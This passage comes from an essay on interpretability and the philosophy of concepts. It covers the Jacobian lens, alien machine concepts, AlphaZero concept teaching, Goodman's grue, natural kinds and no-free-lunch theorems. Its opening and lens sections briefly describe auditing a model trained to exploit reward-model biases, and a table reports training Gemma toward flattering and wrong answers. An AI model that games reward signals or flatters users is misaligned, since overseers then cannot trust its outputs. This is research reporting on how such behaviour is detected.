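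In an earlier study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, agents with a sparse autoencoder did succeed when it had been trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed when those documents were left out. Sparse autoencoders may therefore have worked partly as an elaborate substitute for an ordinary search of the training data. In the later audit, agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training often found the Oxford documents almost at once. They did better than agents with all the data, which mostly searched the data from the second stage.

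The success of natural language autoencoders depended on some favourable choices. The researchers trained them on general text that excluded the invented documents, but they started from a copy of the model under investigation, which had already learned about the study. They also chose a layer where earlier work had found activity related to reward models. At a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An investigator who did not know what to look for would have to try several layers.

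### The Jacobian lens and J-space

A cheaper way to turn activations into words is to ask which words they make the model more likely to produce. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues introduce a tool for this called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how a slight change in its activations would change the final layer's activations, both at the same token and at later ones. They average the result over 1,000 texts:

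J = average of ∂(final activations, now or later) ÷ ∂(activations now)

The model's last step turns the final activations into a score for each token in its vocabulary. Combining that step with J gives every token its own direction in the earlier layer. If that layer's activations point strongly along the direction for "orange", they tend to make the model output "orange" at some point, though not necessarily as the next token.

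In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one, though neither number appeared in the output.

The J-space consists of the activations that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can produce together. About 25 are typically active at once. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations, compared with 60% to 80% for natural language autoencoders.

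For an average concept, only 6% to 7% of the variance in its activations lay in the J-space, but this small share has a large effect on the model's answers. The researchers prompted the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, then tried to replace its choice by changing its activations. The replacement reached the model's top five answers 59% of the time when they used only the portion inside the J-space, and 5% of the time when they used the much larger portion outside it, scaled to the same size.

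Patterns outside the J-space can also affect the model's behaviour. When the model continued a story set in the past, it used the past tense correctly, but the word "past" did not appear in the lens unless the researchers had asked when the story took place. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a similar experiment on a passage in Spanish. Changing the J-space altered Claude's answer to a question that depended on the passage's language, but Claude still continued the passage in good Spanish.

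Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position across a range of layers. The model could then hardly answer questions that required several steps of reasoning without writing the steps down, but it judged the sentiment of a text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Shortcuts may often affect this kind of quick classification, so a model could rely on a shortcut without its name ever appearing in the lens.

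The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the flaws of reward models, so it can give investigators useful leads. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* predicts that it will be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses and will give many false positives. In its basic form, the lens can name only what fits in a single token, so it cannot label a pattern that takes a phrase to describe. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some distinctions fit no human term, and the lens could not label those either.

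## Concepts for which people have no word

A pattern may lack a name only because nobody has needed one. The claim that no human term could ever fit it is much stronger.

Some patterns inside networks already have names. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its activations. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) reports that researchers have found one such concept, king safety, in chess programs.

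Other patterns have no name but can be fully described in one sentence. For example, Pierucci and colleagues imagine a structure in a language model that makes the first and fifteenth words of a text more likely to contain the letter "a". Some patterns, such as the plans in AlphaZero's games that surprised grandmasters, can be learned only with effort. Finally, there might be patterns that nobody can put in human terms. Pierucci and colleagues suggest a hypothetical model that treats several seemingly unrelated internal states as interchangeable, although nobody can say what they have in common.

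Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish between C_M, the set of concepts available to the machine, and C_H, the set available to the person interpreting it. If a concept is in C_M but not in C_H, the person doesn't have it yet. It is an alien concept if it also affects the model's computation and no effort, translation or explanation could make it understandable to people.

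The set of human concepts changes over time, so the lack of a word for a concept is poor evidence that the concept is alien to humans. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this standard, "smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago, and people have probably lost many hunting concepts that their ancestors had 100,000 years ago.

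Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. They also propose a weaker version, that people can understand most of what is important. They do not argue for either version or define the class, but they think that research into the internals of networks cannot succeed unless at least the weaker version is true.

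### An argument from counting

Pierucci and colleagues argue that a network has room for distinctions that people cannot describe:

1. At any moment, a network's internal state is a list of activations.
2. Any way of sorting the possible states into two groups is a distinction. One group might be the states in which the model represents Paris, but an arbitrary selection counts too.
3. Every description, whether in words, mathematics or code, is a finite string of symbols. One could therefore number all the descriptions 1, 2, 3 and so on.
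4. If an activation can be any real number, there are infinitely many states. A theorem by the mathematician Georg Cantor then implies that nobody could number all the distinctions in this way.
5. Some distinctions therefore have no description.

To see why the fourth step holds, pick a different state for each description. Then form a group by including state 1 only if description 1 leaves it out, state 2 only if description 2 leaves it out, and so on. The group disagrees with every description about at least one state, so none of them describes it. (These instructions don't describe it either, because following them requires a complete list of what every description means, which the language itself cannot supply.)

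The mathematics is sound, but it does not show which distinctions a trained network uses. The same reasoning shows that some sets of whole numbers have no description, but it does not follow that pocket calculators use those sets. Every distinction that a network computes has a description. For example, if some internal states lead a classifier to answer "cow", the parameters of the remaining layers, written out in full, specify exactly which states do so. A network with finitely many parameters, each stored to a fixed number of digits, could not compute a distinction that has no finite description.

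The fourth step also fails for real computers, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, because a computer stores each activation with limited precision. A 16-bit activation has 65,536 possible values. The number of distinctions among these values has almost 20,000 digits, but each distinction can be described by an 8-kilobyte table with a yes or no for every value. For a layer of 2,304 such activations, the table would need 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ entries, too many to store.

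The remaining gap is between short and long descriptions. N states allow 2ᴺ distinctions, but fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ strings are shorter than N − 10 bits, so fewer than one distinction in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than its N-bit table. But nearly all of these distinctions are arbitrary selections of states, which Pierucci and colleagues do not count as representations. They agree that only experiments can show whether trained models use distinctions that people lack concepts for.

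They also point out that research so far has been likely to miss such distinctions. A probe can find only what someone has thought to label. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but researchers usually judge them by whether people can name the features they find. The familiar concepts that researchers keep finding may therefore partly reflect how they search. This is a good reason not to treat the lack of alien concepts in the literature as evidence against them, but it is not evidence that they exist. Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap with human concepts, because language models learn mostly from human text.

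### Locating a representation without saying what it means

The most useful part of their proposal is that it separates locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have located a representation when they can detect, measure and change it, and they can do this without knowing what it means. For example, suppressing the autoencoder part that others had labelled "references to coffee" changed what the model wrote about a funeral, and this effect was real whether or not the label was right.

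Pierucci and colleagues look for three signs of a representation with no human counterpart. First, researchers can find the same structure repeatedly across a defined set of contexts. Second, changing it has consistent effects that random changes of similar size do not have. Third, attempts to interpret it give weak or conflicting answers, even though the structure stays the same. Since a search through many structures will turn up some striking effects by chance, they recommend confirming each effect on new data.

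These requirements exclude much of what a large activation space contains. For example, averaging a model's activations for "love" and for "Gödel's second incompleteness theorem", a result about the limits of proof, gives a point for which people have no concept. Any two activations have an average, so this point would matter only if it lay in a stable region that the model used in later computation and that systematically affected what it wrote.

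The third sign is the weakest because it depends on the methods and people available at the time. An interpretation may fail because the method is poor, or because the concept is hard to describe even though people could learn it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had explored. They searched for a direction v in activation space, with few non-zero entries, such that

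v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations in the preferred continuation and z⁻ for those in a worse one. Such a direction may represent something that the preferred plan increases, such as the activity of the pieces. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. They used only positions on which a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

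Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether the method could find real concepts by applying it to ones that already have names, in an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). In one late layer, the directions it found gave the right ordering for 99% of new examples involving particular pieces, 92% of those involving strategic themes, and 76% of those involving concepts from Stockfish, another chess program.

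The researchers then discarded most of the unnamed candidates. To find concepts that examples could teach, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. To find concepts that were new to people, they tried to reconstruct each direction from activations on AlphaZero's own games and from activations on human games. They kept only the directions they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

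Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the final test. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and solved new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
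|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their overall score rose from 25% to 47%. It rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, then retreated it to that square. A few moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which would have lost the game if the pawn had not moved. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero advanced a pawn close to its own king, which players usually avoid. The grandmaster called this idea "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying the solutions and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues admit that it is unclear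 exactly what the examples have in common for AlphaZero.

The experiment is small, and the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues reply that players at this level already search for non-obvious ideas. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles could have shown which explanation is right. The researchers also kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, so the results cannot show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people cannot learn. They do suggest that people can start to use a machine's concept before anyone can describe it.

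### New words for machine concepts

People who have learned an unnamed concept still find it awkward to discuss. Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose coining words for concepts that machines have and people lack. A word is shorter than a description and combines easily with others, as "house" does in "houseboat". A new word can also keep people from assuming that they already understand a concept. Researchers once found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". Calling its concept "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind them that it probably differs from the human concept in ways they have yet to discover.

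One objection is that existing words are enough, since a long description can always replace a missing word. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but think long descriptions would make communication too cumbersome. If the objection is right, though, no concept is alien, and new words are only a convenience. Another objection is that machine concepts will become more like human ones as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that systems with superhuman abilities are likely to widen the gap. They also concede that people can use a name to refer to a concept without understanding it.

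In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on Gemma, a small Google language model. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents this word. Each training example was a request ending in "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, followed by an answer with a certain property, such as being one sentence long.

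The researchers then asked the model what the word meant. A stronger model condensed the replies into one description, and the researchers replaced the word with this description to see whether it had the same effect. They also tried one-word synonyms that Gemma offered. In the table, 0% means the answers were no different from normal and 100% means they matched the training examples.

| Property of the answers | New word | Description | Best synonym |
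|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven properties | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Some of the synonyms made little sense to people. In an early trial, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. A model's description of a concept can therefore control a model without telling people much about the concept.

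The researchers chose all seven properties themselves, so they mostly used these words to teach human concepts to a machine. They came closer to naming a machine concept with a word for answers that a Gemini model gave a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when they used the word, and 28% when they gave it five examples instead. But the experiment measured whether the word controlled Gemma and did not test whether people learned what makes Gemini give an answer a high probability.

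*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models could teach such concepts in conversation. For example, a model that played chess like AlphaZero might keep track of what a player already understood and choose puzzles just beyond it. The paper presents this as a research direction and warns that it depends on the model cooperating.

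### When a network represents a human concept

Researchers need a standard for when a network represents a concept before they can find out whether that concept matches a human one. Freiesleben gives two conditions. First, some part of the network must be active when the input is an instance of the concept. Second, removing or changing that part must remove or change the concept's effect on the model's predictions. For example, if a part represents addition, it should be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network should fail at sums it could do before.

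Freiesleben thinks that networks learn both human and non-human concepts. He notes that developers can reuse parts of a trained network for a new task, which he takes as evidence that networks learn general concepts. His evidence for non-human concepts is the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. He speculates that more concepts are useful for prediction than people use.

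He is much more sceptical that single neurons or other small units represent human concepts. In a well-known study of image networks, researchers compared the region that most activated a unit with the region people had marked as showing a concept. They divided the area of overlap by the total area the two regions covered, and counted any result above 4% as a match. Even the best examples they showed reached only about 30%. In one network, they matched up to 37 units with "airplane". Follow-up work found that removing units reduced accuracy on the relevant class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Such units barely meet the first condition and often fail the second. This is not evidence that the network lacks a concept, since the concept could be spread over many units.

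### What would count as an alien concept

Freiesleben's first condition requires examples that people have already recognised as instances of the concept, so researchers cannot use it to find an alien concept. The second condition still applies. Researchers could start with a structure they can reliably locate in a model, and show that changing it has specific effects on new inputs. They would also have to rule out that the structure is a bundle of ordinary patterns, like the autoencoder part that responded to hazards, formative experiences and cameras.

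The best evidence would come from a teaching experiment like the one with the grandmasters. Experts would study many examples, with feedback, plenty of time and the best available explanations, and then predict when the structure was active in new cases and what changing it would do. If another network learned to do this from the same examples but the experts stayed at chance, the examples must contain enough information, and the difficulty must lie with the people. Repeated failures with different experts and teaching methods would make it increasingly likely that the concept was alien, but could not prove it, because a better explanation might still succeed.

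An expert might also learn to make the predictions without being able to explain how. The concept would then be learnable but impossible to put into words. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe alien concepts as both untranslatable and incomprehensible, so their definition doesn't clearly cover this case. If the expert could teach the skill through examples, as a chess teacher does with puzzles, it would be reasonable to count the concept as human.

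The non-robust features in photographs meet part of this standard, since a new classifier could learn them although people cannot see them. But people can sometimes understand a pattern without being able to see it. In the earlier example, nobody could see the extra brightness in the cow pictures, yet "slightly brighter on average" describes the pattern exactly.

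## Goodman, Quine and whether nature favours some categories

In the cow example, shape and grass always occurred together in the training pictures, so the pictures could not show which one a model should rely on. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that every set of observations leaves such choices open. If he was right, people who find a network's categories strange need a reason to think their own are better.

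### Green and grue

David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Goodman thought that question had no answer and asked instead which resemblances people may extend to new cases. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but a man in a room who is a third son doesn't support the claim that all the men in the room are third sons. Both generalisations have the same grammatical form, so grammar doesn't explain the difference. Goodman called a predicate projectible if people can properly extend it from observed cases to new ones.

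Goodman invented the predicate "grue" to show how hard it is to say which predicates are projectible. Its definition uses a future time t, such as the start of 2040. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry, an object is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. An object doesn't have to change colour to be grue.

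Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the green hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined in 2041 will be green, while the grue hypothesis predicts that it will be blue. Since t could be any future time and blue could be any other colour, the same evidence fits endless incompatible predictions.

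An obvious reply is that "grue" mentions a date and "green" does not. Goodman answered with a second invented word. An object is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define ours like this:

- Green: examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen.
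- Blue: examined before t and bleen, or not examined before t and grue.

They have to mention a date to define "green". The two sets of definitions mirror each other exactly, so logic alone gives no reason to prefer either language.

### Entrenchment

Goodman himself appealed to how people have used the words. They have made many more predictions with "green", or with words that pick out the same things, than with "grue", so he called "green" better entrenched. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other.

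Goodman thought that "green" is the right category because it is entrenched, not the other way round. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, notes that the preference for green might then be only a historical accident. If our ancestors had talked about grue, the same rule would now lead us to expect blue emeralds.

The rule also handles scientific change badly. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, points out that an old theory with a long list of patches would be better entrenched than a simple and accurate new one. He also asks how anyone would count past uses. A kitchen experiment repeated thousands of times a day should presumably not outweigh one that took physicists twenty years to prepare. Goodman let a new predicate inherit entrenchment from the older one it derives from, but an invisible feature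 in a photograph may not derive from anything people have talked about. His rule would favour a hypothesis about fur over one about such a feature whenever both fitted the photographs equally well.

### Quine on evolved similarity

W. V. Quine argued in 1969 that our preference for the category green is not an accident. In a passage quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he says our sense of similarity is part of our animal nature and presumably a product of natural selection. Creatures that grouped things in line with nature's regularities made better predictions and were more likely to survive. On this account, green things look alike to us because noticing them was useful to our ancestors.

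But all of this selection took place before t. If t is still in the future, an ape that expected fruit to be grue would have chosen the same fruit as an ape that expected it to be green. Evolution can explain why we find green natural, but both apes would have been equally successful, so their success can't show that green is the better guide from now on. Quine didn't claim to offer a proof. He was willing to use biology to explain why induction works, although biology itself relies on induction. Buckner describes the result as a justification that later evidence could defeat.

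Quine also thought that science outgrows the animal sense of similarity. A whale looks like a fish, but a zoologist who knows its anatomy and ancestry groups it with cows. Quine expected mature sciences to "slough off the muddy old notion of kind or similarity piecemeal", until the only predicates that mattered were those in the most successful theories. Science would then no longer depend on what looks alike to people, but the riddle would return, because success means fitting the evidence and "all emeralds are grue" has fitted it perfectly.

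### The ugly duckling theorem

Counting the properties that two things share cannot replace instinct as a way to define similarity, because the count is the same for every pair of things. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved this in the 1960s. His result is known as the ugly duckling theorem, because by this measure a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

A small case shows why. Take three pictures: a cow on grass, a cow on a beach, and an empty meadow. Count as a predicate any way of dividing the pictures into those it applies to and those it doesn't. Each picture can be in or out, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 predicates:

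| Predicate | Cow on grass | Cow on a beach | Empty meadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cow nor grass | no | no | no |
| Both cow and grass | yes | no | no |
| Cow but no grass | no | yes | no |
| Grass but no cow | no | no | yes |
| Cow | yes | yes | no |
| Grass | yes | no | yes |
| Exactly one of cow and grass | no | yes | yes |
| Cow or grass, or both | yes | yes | yes |

The two cows share two predicates, "cow" and the one in the last row. The cow on a beach and the empty meadow also share two, "exactly one of cow and grass" and the one in the last row, although they seem to have nothing in common. The other cow and the empty meadow share "grass" and the one in the last row.

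Any two of n objects share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² predicates, because a predicate they share must apply to both of them and may or may not apply to each of the other n − 2. With ten objects, every pair shares 256 of the 1,024 predicates.

Whether "exactly one of cow and grass" seems like a real property or a logical trick depends on which words a language treats as basic. Suppose a language has the basic words "cow" and "odd", where "odd" describes pictures that show exactly one of cow and grass. Its speakers would define "grass" as "exactly one of cow and odd", so grass would seem like the trick to them, just as green does to speakers whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen".

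The two cows are more similar only if some predicates count for more than others. If "cow" counts three times and everything else once, the two cows score 4 and the other pairs still score 2. The theorem shows that any measure of similarity needs weights and that counting cannot supply them, but not that all groupings are equally good. In animals, evolution supplies some of the weights. In a network, they depend on the data, the loss and the details of training, so a network may group pictures differently from people without either making a mistake.

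### Natural properties and natural kinds

David Lewis proposed in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that the world determines how much weight each property carries. Some properties, probably including mass and electric charge, are perfectly natural, and things that share them really resemble each other. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Green would have a long definition, but grue's would be longer because it would also need a date and a second colour. On this view, Goodman's reversal fails because everyone's definitions must start from the perfectly natural properties, whatever terms they treat as basic in their own language.

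We cannot tell by observation which properties are natural, because a rival who believed that grue-like properties were fundamental would have exactly the same observations as Lewis. Lewis thought the distinction between natural and other properties was worth accepting because it helped with many problems in philosophy, but this gives a researcher no way to test whether a particular feature in a network is natural.

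Richard Boyd looked for something easier to investigate, and proposed that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of underlying causes. Coyotes resemble one another because they share ancestors, interbreed and develop in similar ways, though a coyote can lack a typical property, such as a fourth leg, and still be a coyote. Emeralds are green mostly because of traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal. These traces don't depend on when somebody first looks at the stone, so we can expect the next emerald to be green.

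A scientist would answer Goodman this way, but the answer assumes that chromium will behave the same way after t, which is itself a projection. The philosopher Carl Craver also objects that people's interests help to decide where one causal mechanism ends and another begins. Common ancestry unites coyotes as a group, but also the dog family and all mammals, so causes alone don't determine which of these groups should be a category. The people who labelled the wildlife pictures chose between such groups when they made coyotes one class and all birds another.

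The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists criteria that philosophers have suggested for natural kinds, such as supporting inferences from one member to another and having sharp boundaries. Chemical elements do well on both. Chlorine atoms have 17 protons and argon atoms have 18, and no atom has a number in between, so the boundary between them doesn't depend on human choice. Many familiar categories do less well. "Jade" covers two different minerals, and biologists no longer think that reptiles form a natural kind. A classifier could label jade exactly as jewellers do, and its category would still include two minerals.

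John Dupré concludes that the world contains many real divisions that cut across one another. Florists count calla and canna lilies as lilies, although botanists place neither in the genus *Lilium*, and Dupré considers both classifications legitimate. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, accepts that some classifications are more natural than others but denies that the natural ones form a single well-defined class.

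People can't make a category succeed just by agreeing on it, because their agreement doesn't determine whether anything belongs to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example of Hacking's in which people came up with the categories "child abuse" and "satanic ritual abuse" at particular times and for particular purposes. Investigators found many real cases of the first, but a British inquiry in the 1990s found no evidence for any of the reported cases of the second.

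### Scorzato's appeal to measurement

Scorzato thinks that Goodman's riddle has a solution, and that philosophers have missed it because they treat measurement and simplicity separately. He starts from the fact that every measurement has some uncertainty. He assumes that a single direct measurement gives a value and a range around it with no gaps. For example, a thermometer reading might be 20 ± 1 degrees, but never "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1".

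Suppose t is midnight, and a gemmologist first examines an emerald at about that time, but her clock may be a minute out. Her instrument shows that the stone is green. In our language, her result is one range of colours and one range of times. In the other language, the stone is grue if she looked just before midnight and bleen if she looked just after, so her result has two separate parts. She can still find out whether things are grue, but only indirectly, by measuring colour and time.

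Scorzato argues that a device built to detect grue directly would either be less precise or have to respond to a new physical quantity, which would make the theory behind it more complicated. Among equally accurate theories, he prefers the one with the shortest assumptions.

Scorzato compares theories by their shortest equivalent formulations, and counts two formulations as equivalent only if they allow the same measurements with the same precision. Without this condition, length would be a useless measure, because anyone could pack a whole theory into one symbol, Ξ, and write it as "Ξ = 0". That formulation usually fails the condition, because nobody can measure Ξ directly with a single unbroken range of error.

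Scorzato's argument identifies a difference between green and grue that goes beyond habit. But the claim that no simple device detects grue relies on current physics, which people developed by projecting ordinary predicates. Scorzato also says that he is describing how scientists choose theories, and he does not try to show that shorter theories are more likely to be right about the future. If his solution works, it explains why scientists choose green, but it leaves open whether predictions based on green will be correct.

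His criterion also would not rule out every pattern that people can't see. In the earlier example, cow pictures were on average very slightly brighter than normal. If a camera measures the brightness of each point directly, the average brightness can be defined in one line, but defining a cow's shape in terms of those points would take an extremely long definition. The brightness pattern may therefore be simpler than the shape by this standard, even though people can't see it.

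### No free lunch

One of machine learning's "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, resembles Goodman's riddle. If we give equal weight to every possible way of labelling the examples a learner has not yet seen, then every learning method makes the same number of mistakes on those examples, on average.

The cow classifiers show how this works. In training, a cow on grass had the label "cow" and a picture with neither had the label "not cow". A cow on a beach and an empty meadow have not come up yet, and there are four ways to label them:

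| Label for the cow on a beach | Label for the empty meadow | Right answers using shape | Right answers using grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| cow | cow | 1 | 1 |
| cow | not cow | 2 | 0 |
| not cow | cow | 0 | 2 |
| not cow | not cow | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1 | 1 |

Any other rule would also average one right answer out of two. Shape is clearly better in the second row. We know that this row is the true one from experience with cows, not from the two training pictures.

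The theorem gives bizarre labellings the same weight as sensible ones, and few people think they are all equally likely in the real world. But saying which are more likely requires an assumption about the world, and Goodman asked which such assumptions are legitimate.

Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, argue that learning methods can still be justified despite the result. It threatens the idea of a method that learns from data alone, but many standard methods also require the user to supply a model, which here means a set of candidate rules. These methods come with a guarantee that, given enough examples, they will probably find a rule that does nearly as well as the best one in that set.

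Suppose a learner has only two rules to choose from, "answer cow if there is a cow shape" and "answer cow if there is grass", and picks the one that makes fewer mistakes on 10,000 random examples. A standard calculation shows that, with at least 95% probability, the chosen rule's error rate on further examples from the same source will be within 3 percentage points of the better rule's. This holds however the labels are assigned, but if both rules are bad, the learner will still end up with a bad rule.

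Sterkenburg and Grünwald's reply explains why it can be reasonable to prefer one learning method to another, but not which rules belong in the set. The guarantee also holds for a set of grue-like rules, and it applies only to new examples from the same source as the old ones. If every example comes from before t, the guarantee doesn't cover emeralds examined later, which are the only ones for which the green and grue rules give different predictions.

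### Buckner's deeper riddle

Quine's answer gave people some reason to trust the similarities they notice but, as Buckner points out, no reason to think that the ones they don't notice are useless for prediction. Natural selection fitted our ancestors to find food and avoid danger, not to predict how proteins fold. Buckner suggests that deep networks may give science a starting point that human perception does not restrict.

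His evidence is the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a classifier learned from invisible alterations to images whose labels looked wrong, and then recognised unaltered photographs. In Goodman's terms, the classifier had successfully projected predicates that people cannot see. Buckner wonders whether sensitivity to such features might also explain why networks are so good at interpreting brain scans, predicting protein folds and finding whole-board strategies in Go. If relying on these features led to more prediction and control, he argues, a pragmatist like Quine should probably welcome them. But explanations based on features nobody can grasp are unlikely to make people feel that they understand anything.

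The experiment shows only that the features carried over to new pictures, not that they would carry over to new circumstances, because the untouched photographs came from the same collection as the altered ones. Grass also carried over to new pictures from the same source. Buckner himself warns that some of the features may be artifacts.

People may also be better at recognising a network's categories than Buckner's proposal suggests. He describes a 2019 study in which Zhou and Firestone showed people meaningless-looking images that networks confidently classify as familiar objects. Participants guessed the label a machine would give at rates well above chance for most of the images. He also cites a study in which subtle changes to pictures misled people who saw them only briefly.

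### Whether different learners converge

If learners that started in different ways arrived at the same categories, this would be some evidence that the categories come from the world and not from the learners. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that something like this is happening. According to their Platonic representation hypothesis, increasingly capable models tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality, even when trained on different tasks and kinds of data, such as text and images.

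Pierucci and colleagues report that Gröger, Wen and Brbić challenged the strongest form of this hypothesis in 2026. Similarity scores for two models' representations need adjusting for the models' size. After this adjustment, the evidence for global convergence was substantially weaker, but the models' local neighbourhoods still matched. For example, two models might both place a bull and a calf closest to a cow, but one might place cows as a group closer to tractors and the other closer to whales. Gröger, Wen and Brbić call their more modest view the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

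Such agreement could come from the data. Most of these models learn from photographs people took and text people wrote about things that interested them, so a model trained on captions and one trained on pictures may both have learned human categories. In the small networks that Stevinson and colleagues studied, closely correlated inputs were enough to make separate networks arrange their features alike, even though the researchers had invented the whole task.

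AlphaZero is a better test, since it never saw a human game of chess but still came to encode many human chess concepts. AlphaZero and human players learned from different games, so the overlap probably comes from chess itself. But they shared the rules and the aim of winning, and outside games learners seldom all have the same aim. Even people, who have much the same eyes and brains, don't fully converge on the same categories. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of Russian, which requires speakers to distinguish lighter blue from darker blue, where English has one general word. Dupré would not be troubled by such differences, because he thinks the world has many real divisions and different learners may find different ones.

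Even complete agreement between models would not solve Goodman's riddle, because researchers measure convergence on examples that already exist. Before t, a model that tracks green and a model that tracks grue could respond identically to every emerald, so any comparison of their activations would show perfect agreement. Researchers can distinguish a classifier that relies on a cow's shape from one that relies on grass by showing both a cow on a beach, but they cannot run an equivalent test for green and grue until after t.

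Convergence would not make the shared categories understandable either. Pierucci and colleagues note that two models could independently settle on the same distinction even if no human concept adequately describes it.

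## The dispute over which patterns in data are real

Goodman asked which patterns people may extend to new cases. Philosophers of science have also argued about which patterns in measurements correspond to anything in the world. Much of this argument began with *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward 1988), which distinguished data from phenomena.

Their main example is the melting point of lead. Suppose the data are five thermometer readings of 327.2, 327.7, 327.4, 327.6 and 327.6 degrees Celsius. The average is 327.5, with a standard error of about 0.1, which indicates how far the average is likely to be from the true value. The phenomenon is that lead melts at about 327.5 degrees. Nobody has observed this directly, since none of the readings is 327.5, but the pattern in the readings is evidence for it.

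A theory of molecular structure might explain why lead melts at about 327.5 degrees, but it could not explain why a particular reading was 327.7. The reading also depends on the purity of the sample, the gap between the thermometer and the metal, how quickly the observer noticed the lead starting to melt, and many other factors. Bogen and Woodward conclude that theories explain phenomena and not data. They also hold that phenomena exist in the world and not just in people's descriptions of it. But any set of data contains many patterns, so anyone who accepts their account needs a way to tell which patterns are evidence of phenomena.

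### Dennett's two criteria

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks whether beliefs are real, and starts with simpler patterns. One of his criteria for a real pattern is whether it allows a shorter description of the data. For example, a bit map of a picture made of 900 black or white dots lists every dot in turn, which takes 900 bits (yes-or-no digits). If the dots form five black bars with nine stray dots, a shorter description can state the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. Identifying one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so listing the nine exceptions takes only about 90. More stray dots make the list longer, and in the noisiest of Dennett's pictures, a description using the rule is no shorter than the bit map.

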